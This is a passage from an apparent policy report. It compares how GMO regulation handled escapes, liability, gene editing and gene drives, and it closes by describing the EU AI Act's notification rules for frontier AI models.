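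The life-years estimate assumes that India could have had a usable Golden Rice in the early 2000s and that people would have eaten it. It also depends on how much beta-carotene survives storage and cooking. The timing assumption is the weakest. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and a later one yielded less in Philippine field trials than the ordinary rice it was meant to replace, so breeders had to start again with a different insertion of the genes. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development scholar Dominic Glover argue that these breeding problems explain more of the delay than activists or regulators do.

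Ingo Potrykus, one of the rice's inventors, blames regulation for much of the breeding delay as well. Strict rules kept early plants in greenhouses, and developers had to choose one insertion to take through the whole approval process before they knew how it would perform in the field. His explanation is plausible, so nobody can neatly divide the lost years between science and law. But Wesseler and Zilberman's figure is a projection of what the rice could have done had it been available, and the rice wasn't ready for most of the decade the figure covers.

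The direct cost of complying with the rules in the Philippines was small, with Phillips and Williams listing an early estimate of $134,500. The developers applied for food approval in 2017, received it in December 2019, and got permission for commercial planting in July 2021. Farmers had begun to grow the rice when the Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024, along with one for pest-resistant eggplant. The court applied the precautionary principle, found no scientific consensus on safety, and halted planting until the government could show that the crops were safe and met all legal requirements. It imposed this strong form of precaution after the regulator had already assessed the risks.

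The delay since 2021 is therefore easier to blame on the legal system than the delay before 2017. No one has measured the health effects of either delay, because few people have eaten Golden Rice regularly. Vitamin capsules and fortified food also reach many of the same children, so the number the rice could help changes over time.

### How much was due to regulation?

Some crops failed even after winning approval. Monsanto sold a pest-resistant potato in the United States in the late 1990s but withdrew it in 2001, after large fast-food chains told their suppliers not to use it. Other American crops also failed in the market after regulators cleared them, for reasons Subramaniam and Reed discuss. Vandals destroyed a French trial of modified grapevines in 2010, in which researchers had invested €1 million, according to Beghin and colleagues.

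Economists can model these causes separately. In *New Plant Engineering Techniques, R&D Investment, and International Trade* (2022), Marette, Disdier and colleagues model investment as depending on what consumers will pay, the chance that research fails and the cost of approval. Economists can use such a model to work out when each factor would stop a project, but not which one stopped a particular project in 1999. The causes also affect each other. A long public fight over approval can frighten consumers, who then elect ministers who vote against approval.

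Comparing countries shows the effect of the rules only if the countries are otherwise similar. Ludlow and colleagues call the Cartagena Protocol one of the biggest barriers to innovation in biotechnology, and show that 19 of the 49 member countries in their table grew modified crops, compared with five of the six non-members. They concede that this does not prove causality. Several of the non-members were already large exporters of modified grain, which gave them a reason not to join. Ludlow and colleagues also blame precaution for a fall in Europe's share of world agricultural research from a third in 1995 to under 8% in 2014, but they cite an industry web page about research on chemical pesticides.

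It cites stronger evidence from Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Mose Wingender (2023), who compared national harvests as modified seed became available for different crops, in different countries and at different times. This design removes influences that affect a whole country or a whole crop equally. They estimated that bans on planting had held the world's gains from modified seed to about a third of their potential. The estimate leaves out crops that were never developed, and it rests on the assumption that farmers in countries with bans would have taken up the seed much as farmers elsewhere did.

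Recent exemptions for gene-edited plants offer a more direct test, because some governments removed the approval cost while consumers and patents stayed much the same. After Argentina began treating many of these plants as conventional, Agustina Whelan and colleagues (2020) found that small companies and public institutes accounted for a far larger share of proposed products than under the GMO rules. That supports the link between fixed costs and concentration, although gene editing is also a cheaper technique. These figures cover proposed products, not crops in cultivation. The Swiss Federal Office for the Environment has published a survey for organisations in Argentina, Canada, Japan and the United States about which of these plants farmers are growing. One early American product, a soybean with healthier oil, reached the market in 2019 without the usual GMO approval. Its developer, Calyxt,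 struggled to make money from it and merged with a competitor in 2023.

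## What harm did the rules prevent, and who paid when organisms escaped?

Nobody falls ill from a crop that a regulator keeps off the market, whether the crop was dangerous or harmless. The good safety record of modified crops could therefore mean that the rules worked or that the risk was small to begin with. Pioneer's abandoned soybean, which contained a Brazil-nut allergen, is a rare case of avoided harm that can be identified.

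Researchers can try to separate the two explanations by comparing countries with lighter and heavier rules. They can also study cases where an unapproved crop escaped containment and got into fields or food. These cases come closest to showing what would have happened without the rule.

### Health on two sides of the Atlantic

The United States regulates modified crops more lightly than Europe does. Its Food and Drug Administration (FDA) invites companies to consult it before they sell a modified food but does not require them to. By 2018, the agriculture department's plant health service, APHIS, had not refused any of 127 petitions to free a crop from its controls, although companies had withdrawn a few, according to the magazine High Country News.

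The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), written by a committee of 20 experts, contains the most thorough comparison of health in the two regions. It compares disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people have eaten modified crops since the mid-1990s, with trends in the United Kingdom and western Europe, where they eat far less of them. Cancer rates changed in similar ways in both regions. Autism diagnoses rose in both the United States and the United Kingdom, as did coeliac disease, which had begun to rise in the United States before the crops arrived. The committee found no sign that modified food had increased obesity, diabetes, kidney disease or allergies. Livestock that ate modified feed stayed as healthy as before.

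A small effect on a common disease could easily go undetected in national trends. The committee acknowledged biases in the data and noted that many animal feeding trials were too small to detect real differences. Its evidence also covered only a few crops, nearly all engineered for insect resistance, weedkiller tolerance or both. Later European monitoring of MON 810 maize suggests the same conclusion as the committee's, but it covers only one crop.

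The comparison suggests that Europe's extra caution spared Europeans little or no illness from the crops that Americans were eating. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of having no rules at all, because American companies still had to satisfy some regulators and could expect lawsuits if they sold something harmful. It also provides no evidence about crops that developers dropped before applying.

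The committee found no conclusive evidence that modified crops had caused environmental problems, but long-term environmental changes are hard to trace to one cause. For example, the number of monarch butterflies that survive each winter had fallen, and their caterpillars eat milkweed, which the weedkiller glyphosate destroys. Studies had not shown that glyphosate caused the decline, but researchers disagreed about whether it had played any part.

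### Resistant weeds and insects

The committee did find one clear harm. Farmers who grew glyphosate-tolerant crops often sprayed the same weedkiller year after year, and in many places weeds evolved resistance to it. Those farmers then needed other weedkillers or more ploughing.

Insects evolved resistance to Bt crops more slowly in the United States, where the government required high-dose plants and refuges like those in Spain. Resistance appeared where the dose was lower or farmers did not maintain refuges. In India, the law required refuges but few farmers planted them, and the pink bollworm, a cotton pest, became widely resistant to two Bt toxins.

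This is probably the best evidence that a rule for modified crops prevented harm. For years American regulators required farmers to manage resistance in insects but left resistance in weeds largely to farmers and seed companies, and the weeds became the bigger problem. The comparison is imperfect because a Bt plant makes its toxin all season, while weeds face glyphosate only when somebody sprays it, so the two kinds of resistance call for different precautions. But India's experience supports the same conclusion and also suggests that the rule does little good unless farmers follow it.

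### Six escapes into food and feed

In 2008 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted six US cases since 2000 in which an unauthorised modified crop had entered food, animal feed or crops grown for either. None had caused any known harm to health.

That is only partly reassuring, because four of the six crops closely resembled varieties that regulators had already reviewed, so there was little reason to expect harm. The most worrying trait belonged to a maize from the company ProdiGene, which made a protein for a pig vaccine. In 2002 government inspectors found the maize growing among soybeans in a former trial field. Before the company removed it, the harvested soybeans went to a grain store holding 500,000 bushels. The agriculture department had all the grain destroyed before any left the store. The FDA said that even this maize would not have endangered anyone in such a small amount.

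Government inspectors detected only one of the six, ProdiGene's maize. Outside laboratories detected four, and a developer found the last in its own seed. The agriculture department also recorded 98 possible releases into the environment between January 2003 and August 2007, most of which companies had reported themselves. Its inspectors found violations in only about 4% of the permits they checked in 2005–07, but they did not routinely test plants around a trial field for escaped genes. They could therefore have missed escapes at sites that passed inspection.

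### StarLink maize

StarLink was a pest-resistant maize from Aventis CropScience. In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed it in animal feed but not in human food, because its insecticidal protein might cause allergies. The approval depended on farmers, truck drivers and grain stores keeping StarLink apart from other yellow maize. They failed, and StarLink also pollinated maize in neighbouring fields.

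In 2000 an outside laboratory found traces of StarLink maize in taco shells. Food companies recalled more than 300 products, and the government bought StarLink grain at a premium of 25 cents a bushel, which Aventis agreed to reimburse. An EPA panel concluded that the protein in StarLink had a medium probability of being an allergen. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention investigated people who reported reactions and could not confirm that the maize had caused any of them. Government tests in 2006 and 2007 found no trace of the protein.

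The commercial damage was much easier to see. Sales to Japan fell by more than 20% in a year and sales to South Korea by more than 70%, though competition from Argentina and Brazil contributed. GAO cites an estimate that maize growers lost $26 million to $288 million in revenue, while the federal government paid an additional $172 million to $776 million in price support. If the two low estimates correspond to each other, and the two high estimates do too, taxpayers bore roughly three quarters or more of the combined loss. Aventis and a seed company settled with farmers in 2003 for about $110 million.

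The EPA stopped approving crops for feed alone. It also began requiring developers of pest-resistant crops to supply a quick test for the new gene, so that others could detect the gene if it escaped.

### LibertyLink rice

In July 2006 Bayer CropScience told the US government that an unapproved rice, engineered to tolerate the company's Liberty weedkiller, had been found in ordinary long-grain rice. Months later a second unapproved Bayer rice turned up in a variety sold by BASF. Both the engineered and the ordinary rice had grown at a research station linked to Louisiana State University. The agriculture department investigated for more than a year but could not establish whether seeds had mixed or plants had cross-pollinated, and it took no enforcement action.

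The government declared the first rice safe and freed it from regulation that November, but foreign markets stayed closed. Japan had banned American long-grain rice, and European ports turned away so many shipments that trade with Europe effectively ended. Europe had taken up to a tenth of American long-grain exports. A study for Greenpeace put the worldwide cost at between $741 million and $1.285 billion. Greenpeace had an interest in a high figure, but in 2011 Bayer agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million.

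### The bentgrass that spread

Scotts, a lawn-care company, and Monsanto engineered creeping bentgrass, a grass used on golf greens, to tolerate the herbicide glyphosate, so that groundskeepers could kill weeds without killing the grass. In 2002, before the grass was approved for sale, growers planted 162 hectares of it for seed in central Oregon. Unlike maize, bentgrass survives from year to year without cultivation. Its seeds are tiny, wind carries its pollen, and wild relatives grow nearby.

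In August 2003 windstorms blew seed out of the fields, and pollen fertilised ordinary bentgrass as far as 21 kilometres away. The growers removed the crop that summer. To see whether the engineered gene persisted, Zapiola and Mallory-Smith (2017), in *Pollen-mediated gene flow from transgenic perennial creeping bentgrass*, collected seed from wild-growing grasses for four years, grew it in a greenhouse and sprayed the seedlings with glyphosate. Among seedlings from ordinary bentgrass plants, 2.7% carried the gene in 2003, 1.25% in 2004, 0.25% in 2005 and none in 2006. However, they had searched different areas each year, and in 2006 they still found the gene in the offspring of redtop, a related species. At least 90% of the seedlings from escaped engineered plants were resistant.

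A second invasion came from other fields in Idaho. By 2010 the grass had crossed the Snake River and was clogging irrigation ditches in Malheur County, Oregon. Glyphosate had been the only weedkiller approved for use near water there. High Country News reported that clean-up cost about $250,000 a year and that nobody expected to eradicate the grass.

In 2007 Scotts paid a $500,000 fine, the legal maximum. In 2015 it promised the government not to sell the grass and to continue control work for three years. After that, it had to provide only advice and technical help until 2023. The federal regulator, APHIS, stopped regulating the grass in January 2017. Its *Record of Decision* explains that the agency could regulate an engineered plant only as a likely plant pest, a legal category that covers organisms such as insects, fungi and parasitic plants. The agency conceded that the grass might be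 harder to control near water but considered it manageable, and said it had no legal basis for continuing to regulate it. By then Malheur County had declared the grass a noxious weed, which obliges landowners to remove it. Carol Mallory-Smith, a weed scientist who had studied the escape, objected in Newsweek's *USDA Agrees to Not Regulate Genetically Modified Grass On the Loose* that growers who had no part in introducing the grass now had to control it.

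It is harder to say how much ecological damage the grass has done. Tolerance to glyphosate helps a plant only where somebody sprays glyphosate. *Annual Glyphosate Treatments Alter Growth of Unaffected Bentgrass (Agrostis) Weeds* describes an experiment that imitated the trait in ordinary bentgrass. The plants grew larger and flowered more in sprayed plots, probably because the spray had killed their competitors. Approved crops spread too. A 2010 survey in *The Establishment of Genetically Engineered Canola Populations in the U.S* found canola at 288 of 634 roadside sites in North Dakota, and plants at 231 of those sites carried an engineered gene. Two plants each tolerated two weedkillers, a combination of traits that no company sold. Still, the bentgrass is the clearest case of an experimental organism that nobody could recall.

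### Viptera and mismatched approvals

Viptera, a pest-resistant maize, was released with American regulators' approval and did not escape. The Swiss company Syngenta began selling it in 2011. Syngenta had applied for Chinese import approval in 2010 but did not receive it until December 2014. In November 2013, China began rejecting American shipments with traces of the trait, according to Syracuse Law Review's *Syngenta Settles U.S. Corn Litigation*. Farmers who had never bought the seed lost sales because grain stores mix harvests and pollen drifts between fields.

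China rejected more than a million tonnes of the maize before approving it. The Western Producer's *ADM, Cargill still pursue Syngenta over China GMO corn rejections* cites an industry estimate that farmers and exporters lost up to $2.9 billion. In June 2017 a Kansas jury awarded nearly $218 million to more than 7,000 growers. Syngenta then settled with farmers, grain handlers and ethanol plants across the country for $1.51 billion, according to the University of Maryland's *Syngenta Announces $1.51 Billion Dollar Settlement to MIR162 Class Action Suit*.

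The farmers' lawyers argued that Syngenta had been negligent in selling the seed before a major customer accepted it. The company replied that American approval was enough, and repeated this in AgroPages' *$1.51 billion Syngenta settlement wins final approval*. Only Syngenta could choose the launch date, so it makes sense for it to bear the loss. But if developers have to wait for every large importer to approve a new seed, the slowest government decides when farmers everywhere get it.

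The National Academies call this problem asynchronous approval. It arises when one country approves a crop before another does, or when a developer never applies in a country that the grain later reaches. It also explains much of the damage from StarLink and LibertyLink, since importers refused grain containing traces of crops their countries had not approved. These losses would have been far smaller if importing countries had tolerated small traces or approved the crops at the same time. They resulted from differences between countries' rules and are not evidence that the crops were dangerous.

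Smaller losses within the United States are harder to add up. A government survey published in 2014 found that organic farmers had lost $6 million since 2011 because of unwanted modified material, but it did not cover other farmers who avoid modified seed. The Government Accountability Office later found that the agriculture department still had little data on how often crops mixed or what the mixing cost.

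### Who paid

| Incident | Biological result | Fine | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarLink maize | No confirmed illness | None | About $110 million |
| LibertyLink rice | No known harm | None | Up to $750 million |
| Creeping bentgrass | Escaped plants and hybrids growing wild | $500,000 | None, though Scotts paid for clean-up |
| Viptera maize | No known harm | None | $1.51 billion |

The settlements come to about $2.4 billion, nearly 5,000 times the only fine. American courts made companies pay when farmers could show a lost sale or a lower price. The bentgrass, which did the most lasting biological damage, led to no such settlement, because a clogged ditch or a wild hybrid has no market price and a few rural landowners bore the costs. Private lawsuits therefore gave companies a stronger reason to protect export markets than to protect ecosystems.

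### A treaty on liability

The negotiators of the Cartagena Protocol left liability for later, and its members addressed it in the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, which they adopted in October 2010. The Supplementary Protocol entered into force on 5 March 2018, after 40 ratifications.

The treaty covers significant, measurable damage to biodiversity from LMOs that have crossed a border. It makes the operator, meaning whoever controls the organism, responsible. Depending on national law, this could be the developer, permit holder, exporter, importer or carrier. Once the authorities establish that the organism caused the damage, they must require the operator to contain and repair it, or they may do the work themselves and recover the cost, as the Convention on Biological Diversity explains. The duty also applies before any damage occurs if damage is sufficiently likely without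 prompt action, according to IISD (2018), a Canadian think tank. Countries may excuse operators in cases such as war or natural disaster, and may cap what they owe. Each country's own law still governs claims for lost income or damaged property.

None of the four American incidents would have qualified. Three caused commercial losses but no known damage to biodiversity, and in the fourth, the bentgrass spread from fields inside one country.

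Membership is also low among the countries where it matters most. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Parties to Nagoya* lists 55 parties, fewer than a third of the Cartagena Protocol's members. They include the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Malta, which joined in 2025. Argentina, Canada, Australia, China and the United States have not joined, and Brazil signed in 2012 but has not ratified.

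No government is publicly known to have used the treaty to make an operator repair damage. Perhaps no damage has been serious enough to qualify. But the treaty covers only shipments that began after it took effect for the importing country, and a weed that arrives in one could take years to become noticeable.

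## Did the rules change as evidence came in?

By the 2010s regulators knew far more about modified organisms than when they wrote their first rules. Some regimes revised their rules within three years of new evidence. Others took decades, and one revised its rules, but a court restored the old ones.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

The rules changed fastest in the earliest regime, which covered American laboratories before anyone had engineered a crop. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and joining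 DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They had no evidence of harm and no power to enforce the request, but laboratories seem to have complied. They also called for an international meeting early the next year, so the pause had a date for reconsidering it, unlike Europe's later moratorium on crop approvals.

About 150 people, mostly biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, issued guidelines on this basis in June 1976.

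The guidelines graded containment on two scales. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory where people worked carefully, to P4, a sealed one with airlocks. Biological containment ran from EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3, a strain so weakened that it could hardly survive outside the laboratory, and tests in animals had to confirm this. A researcher copying random pieces of monkey DNA could use a P3 laboratory with an EK3 strain, or a P4 laboratory with the less thoroughly tested EK2. The guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment, including any deliberate release into the environment.

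Evidence soon suggested that these precautions were excessive. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that the laboratory strain could not easily become an epidemic germ. Biologists also discovered that many animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot process, so those genes would rarely work in bacteria. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH then tested the original fear directly by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH relaxed the guidelines in December 1978, two and a half years after issuing them, and again in 1980. By the early 1980s most experiments needed only minimal containment or were exempt.

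Three features made the rules easy to change. They were conditions on research grants, so the NIH director could change them without a vote in Congress. A standing committee, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, met regularly to consider proposed changes. And researchers tested the risk behind the barriers that the guidelines required, so nobody had to release anything to learn whether the barriers were necessary. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research by statute, but none passed. If one had, each relaxation of the rules might have required another act of Congress.

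The arrangement had weaknesses. The guidelines were voluntary for companies, and the NIH policed research that it also funded. The arrangement was also much less flexible outside the laboratory. In 1983 the NIH approved an outdoor test of bacteria altered to protect plants from frost. Opponents sued, and a federal judge blocked the test in 1984 because the agency had not properly examined the environmental effects. The bacteria were not tested in a field until 1987.

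### Europe's opt-outs and the ruling on gene editing

The European Union wrote its regulatory trigger into legislation. Changing it requires a proposal from the Commission, a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority of member governments, which could not agree on individual crops.

The first major amendment, a 2015 directive, kept the same trigger but let governments stop an approved crop from being grown on their territory for reasons unrelated to its safety, such as land use, farm policy or economic effects. A government could ask the company to leave its territory out of the approval, or impose a ban itself and give reasons. By October 2015, 17 countries had asked to be left out entirely, and Belgium and the United Kingdom had asked the same for some of their regions.

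This removed the incentive to present economic or ethical objections as doubts about safety. Supporters also hoped that governments free to ban a crop at home would stop blocking it for their neighbours, but voting hardly changed. In 2017 officials failed to agree on whether to allow the planting of two new pest-resistant maizes, and the Commission, which had approved imports on its own authority, did not do the same for these crops.

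Gene editing then made the old definition harder to apply. Since the first half of the twentieth century, breeders have exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, then kept the useful plants. The 2001 directive exempted this method, called mutagenesis. Newer tools such as CRISPR let a breeder alter DNA at a chosen place, and a French farmers' union, the Confédération paysanne, argued in court that the exemption did not cover these tools. On 25 July 2018 the European Court of Justice agreed, holding that the legislators had meant to exempt only methods with a long safety record. Plants made by methods that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001 were therefore fully subject to GMO law.

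This was a reasonable reading of a precautionary text, but it sorted risks oddly. A wheat with thousands of random, unmapped mutations needed no GMO assessment, while a wheat with one known deletion needed a full dossier, even if the same deletion could arise in nature. The rule was also hard for inspectors to apply. The EU's network of GMO laboratories reported in 2023 that no analytical method can tell apart two plants with identical DNA sequences, whatever process produced them.

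Ministers asked for a study in 2019. The European Commission finished it in 2021, concluding that the old law was unfit for many gene-edited plants, and proposed a new law in 2023. Parliament and the Council adopted the new law on 17 June 2026. According to the Commission, it took effect on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and the old rules cover gene-edited plants until then. The new rules will therefore start to apply almost ten years after the court's ruling.

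### Two categories of edited plant

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers plants that breeders make by editing DNA at chosen places or by inserting DNA from the same species or others that can cross with it. It sorts these plants into two categories.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Those with changes that nature or conventional breeding could also produce | All other plants that the regulation covers |
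| Before release | An authority checks that the plant meets the criteria | Risk assessment and authorisation |
| Labels | On seed and other planting material | On products, as for other GMOs |
| Can a country opt out of planting? | No | Yes |
| Use in organic farming | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Category 1 allows edited plants to have substitutions or insertions of up to 20 DNA letters and deletions of any length, with at most three such changes in any stretch of DNA that codes for a protein. Separate criteria cover longer pieces of DNA from the gene pool. A plant may have no more than 20 changes in total per copy of its genome, so the limit is 40 for ordinary maize, which has two copies, and 120 for bread wheat, which has six.

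A plant that tolerates weedkillers or produces a known insecticide cannot qualify for category 1, however small the change. Experience did shape this rule. Legislators cited the danger of resistant weeds, which had become the clearest harm from earlier crops. They acknowledged that this danger exists "regardless of the breeding technique", yet left conventionally bred weedkiller-tolerant plants outside the regulation.

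The developer must prove that its plant belongs in category 1. If it applies before selling the product, the European Food Safety Authority has 30 working days to check the file, and the Commission has another 30 to prepare a decision. The two steps can take up to about three months, while earlier GMO approvals in the EU took nearly five years on average.

The voting rules also change. For category 1 decisions at EU level, national officials only advise the Commission and cannot block it. The legislators justified this by calling the check technical, since it involves no judgement about acceptable risk. Category 2 keeps the old voting system, so the deadlock may continue there. Plants with genes from species that cannot cross with them, including all Bt maize, stay under the 2001 rules. The legislators saw no sign that the requirements for those plants needed to change, despite more than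 two decades of monitoring.

### Technique or trait

The argument over gene editing is part of an older dispute about what should trigger regulation. Regulators examine an organism because of how it was made under a technique-based rule, and because of its traits under a product-based one. Canada comes closest to the product-based approach. It regulates plants with novel traits, so a weedkiller-tolerant crop needs approval there even if a breeder produced it with chemicals rather than genetic engineering.

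Supporters of product-based rules argue that a weed or an allergen is equally harmful however it arose. The National Academies' committee recommended in 2016 that regulators test new varieties according to how novel and potentially hazardous their characteristics are, whatever the breeding method. Supporters of technique-based rules reply that nobody can list every dangerous trait in advance. A new method may also cause changes its users did not intend, or let them make familiar changes much faster and in new combinations. A developer knows from the start which method it used, but may not know every trait of the result. Lawmakers who use computing power as a trigger for regulating AI models have similarly chosen something they can measure in place of the dangers they fear.

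Under the EU's new law, the technique used to make a plant still determines whether the regulation covers it. The size and number of the plant's genetic changes then determine its category, and a listed trait can move it back to the stricter one. EUbusiness' *EU final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* is therefore only partly right to describe the law as a shift towards judging plants by their final genetics and not by how breeders made them. The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, since altering one DNA letter can disable a gene. The limits on size and number are meant to identify plants that breeding could have produced anyway, so they concern equivalence to ordinary plants and don't measure danger.

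Critics doubt even that these plants are equivalent to conventional ones. Testbiotech's *Carte blanche for a disruptive technology?* (2026) called the threshold of 20 changes arbitrary and estimated that more than 90% of plants made with the new techniques could reach the market without a mandatory environmental risk assessment. France's food safety agency had also questioned the scientific basis of the criteria, but the European Food Safety Authority concluded in 2024 that they were justified. The 90% figure is alarming only if those plants are riskier than conventional ones, which is disputed.

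Slovakia and a group including the German organic breeder Dottenfelder Bio-Saat have challenged the regulation in court, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*, so judges may decide part of the question. During the negotiations, Slovakia's agriculture ministry had argued that category 1 violates the precautionary principle in the EU treaties, European Newsroom reported.

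### An American rule that lasted four years

In the United States, an agency regulation set out which engineered plants the government would regulate, and officials can amend such a regulation without Congress. From 1987 APHIS, the agriculture department's plant health service, regulated an engineered plant if its developer had used a plant pest to make it. The pest was usually *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium used to carry genes into plant cells. A company could avoid the rule by shooting the gene into the cells on tiny metal particles instead.

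Scotts, whose bentgrass had escaped in Oregon, later took this route with Kentucky bluegrass. In 2011 APHIS confirmed that it had no authority over the new grass because Scotts had not used a plant pest to make it. The bluegrass had the same tolerance to glyphosate that made the bentgrass so hard to control.

APHIS replaced the rule in May 2020, after nearly 15 years of proposals, according to Daily Intake's *Federal Court Vacates APHIS GMO Movement Rule* (2025). The new SECURE rule exempted plants with certain changes that conventional breeding could also achieve. For other plants, APHIS reviewed whether the plant and its trait were likely to create a pest risk. It no longer had to assess every new variety, as the Congressional Research Service's *USDA’s SECURE Rule to Regulate Agricultural Biotechnology* explains, so a developer could repeat a familiar modification without starting the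 review again.

On 2 December 2024 a federal court in California struck the rule down. The judge found that the department had made it in violation of the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to give adequate reasons for their decisions. The judge did not find the exempted plants unsafe. The ruling took effect immediately and restored the old trigger and the requirement to petition for each new gene insertion. Decisions APHIS had already issued stayed valid, and the agency restarted its old procedures between January and March 2025, according to APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*.

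In February 2026 APHIS was planning an "Efficiency Rule", under which clearing one product would also clear later insertions of the same kind. In May it asked the public for ideas for broader changes. Morrison Foerster's *USDA Seeks Comments on a Future Regulatory Framework for Modified Organisms* (2026) describes APHIS's questions as a sign that USDA might stop distinguishing engineered organisms from conventional ones.

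England has had similar trouble. GMWatch's *Court papers reveal Defra’s secret bid* reports that a court ruled in 2026 that the government had made its regulations on gene-edited organisms unlawfully, and that ministers decided weeks later to keep their policy of not requiring labels or tracing. An agency or minister can change a rule faster than a legislature can, but a single court can overturn the change if opponents persuade it that the reasons were inadequate.

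### Organisms built to spread

Gene drives may call for stricter rules, so they test whether a regime can tighten its rules as well as relax them. An ordinary gene passes to about half of an animal's offspring. A gene drive copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. If a drive works perfectly, doesn't harm its carriers and makes up a share q of the gene copies in one generation, its share in the next is 1 − (1 − q)². Starting from 1%, it reaches about 47% after six generations and 99% after nine. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London wiped out caged populations of malaria mosquitoes within 11 generations, using a drive that makes females sterile.

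A gene drive's ability to spread through a wild population could make it useful against malaria, but it also undermines the usual precautions. A small field trial may not stay small, and mosquitoes can cross a border with no exporter involved to give notice.

The Cartagena Protocol already covered these organisms, because it defines a living modified organism by the technique used to make it, and the definition is broad enough to include inventions the negotiators had not foreseen. But its advance informed agreement procedure fits them badly, because it applies to intentional shipments. If an organism spreads by itself, the country where the release occurred must notify and consult affected neighbours, but it does not need their consent.

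Campaigners wanted a moratorium on releases. In November 2018 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, the Protocol's parent treaty, instead called on governments to take a precautionary approach and to consider releases, including experimental ones, only after a case-by-case risk assessment and with measures in place to limit harm. They also asked governments, where appropriate, to seek or obtain the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected. The decision has no penalties and does not give neighbouring countries a veto.

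The Protocol's parties then commissioned guidance on assessing gene drives and welcomed it in 2024 as voluntary material. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) reports that governments meeting in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026 adopted decisions on the risk assessment of living modified organisms and on synthetic biology, the broader field that includes gene drives. It has therefore been much easier for the parties to refine how countries assess gene drives than to change who must consent to a release.

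### Who could revise the trigger

| Regime | Where officials wrote the trigger | Who could stop a revision |
|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines | Conditions on research grants | The NIH director and the health secretary |
| US crop rules | Agency regulation | A federal court |
| EU GMO law | Legislation | Parliament, or governments with enough votes to block a majority |
| Cartagena Protocol | Treaty text | Other parties, and each country for itself by not ratifying |

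The order of the table roughly matches how quickly the rules changed. Argentina fits the pattern, since it settled how to treat gene-edited plants through a ministry resolution in 2015, three years before the European court ruled. But quick revisions were useful only if they lasted. The NIH's relaxations lasted partly because new experiments supported them and partly because no court overturned them.

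Review clauses had less effect than one might expect. The Protocol requires its parties to evaluate it at least every five years, and these evaluations have produced guidance and questionnaires but have not changed the trigger. A review puts evidence on the agenda, but anyone who could veto a change to the rules still can.

An expiry date should have more force, but only if the rule or permission lapses when nobody acts to renew it. EU approvals of individual crops last ten years, but an approval continues automatically if its renewal is delayed through no fault of the holder. In 2017, ten years after Monsanto applied to renew the approval of MON 810, governments were still deadlocked and farmers were still planting it. For category 2 plants, the new regulation normally removes the expiry date after the first renewal.

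The EU has at least made part of its new trigger easier to change. The Commission may amend the category 1 limits on the size and number of changes if it publishes a report showing that scientific knowledge has advanced and that the plants would still pose risks similar to those of conventional plants. The amendment takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within two months, which they can extend to four. The Council needs a qualified majority to object, so a minority of governments large enough to block a new law cannot block an amendment. According to the Council of the European Union, several governments were uneasy enough about this power to ask the Council's lawyers for advice. Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time.

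The Commission cannot use this power to change the list of disqualifying traits. If a category 1 trait turned out to cause harm, officials could use emergency powers against particular products, but adding the trait to the list would require new legislation agreed by Parliament and the governments. If the first plant gets its decision in late 2028, the first full evaluation of the law will begin between late 2033 and late 2038.

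## What must a developer do today before releasing a frontier model?

Rules on releasing AI models are much newer than rules on organisms. China's are the oldest of the major ones, having come into force in August 2023, and several others began to apply only in 2026. The rules differ most in whether a developer has to wait for a government's answer. To see how they fit together, suppose an American company is training a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations by its chips) and wants to sell access to it worldwide.

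### Notifying Brussels

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is strictest on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those that could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of such harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

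Under *Article 51* of the Act, a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It can change the 10²⁵ threshold by delegated act, as it now can with the size limits for gene-edited plants, so this trigger should be easier to revise than the one in the 2001 GMO directive.

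Under *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the test or it becomes known that the model will meet it. At a steady pace, the company in the example would pass 10²⁵ operations one twentieth of the way through training. But it chose the size of the training run beforehand, so it probably has to give notice earlier. The Commission could therefore know about the model months before anyone can buy access.

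The company may argue in its notice that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The company must prove this, and the model stays in the category if the Commission is unconvinced. If the Commission itself designated the model, the company can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. An exporter whose seed a country has refused under the Cartagena Protocol also needs new evidence or changed circumstances to ask for a review. Unlike the model, which can stay on sale, the seed stays out of the country in the meantime.

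### The model report

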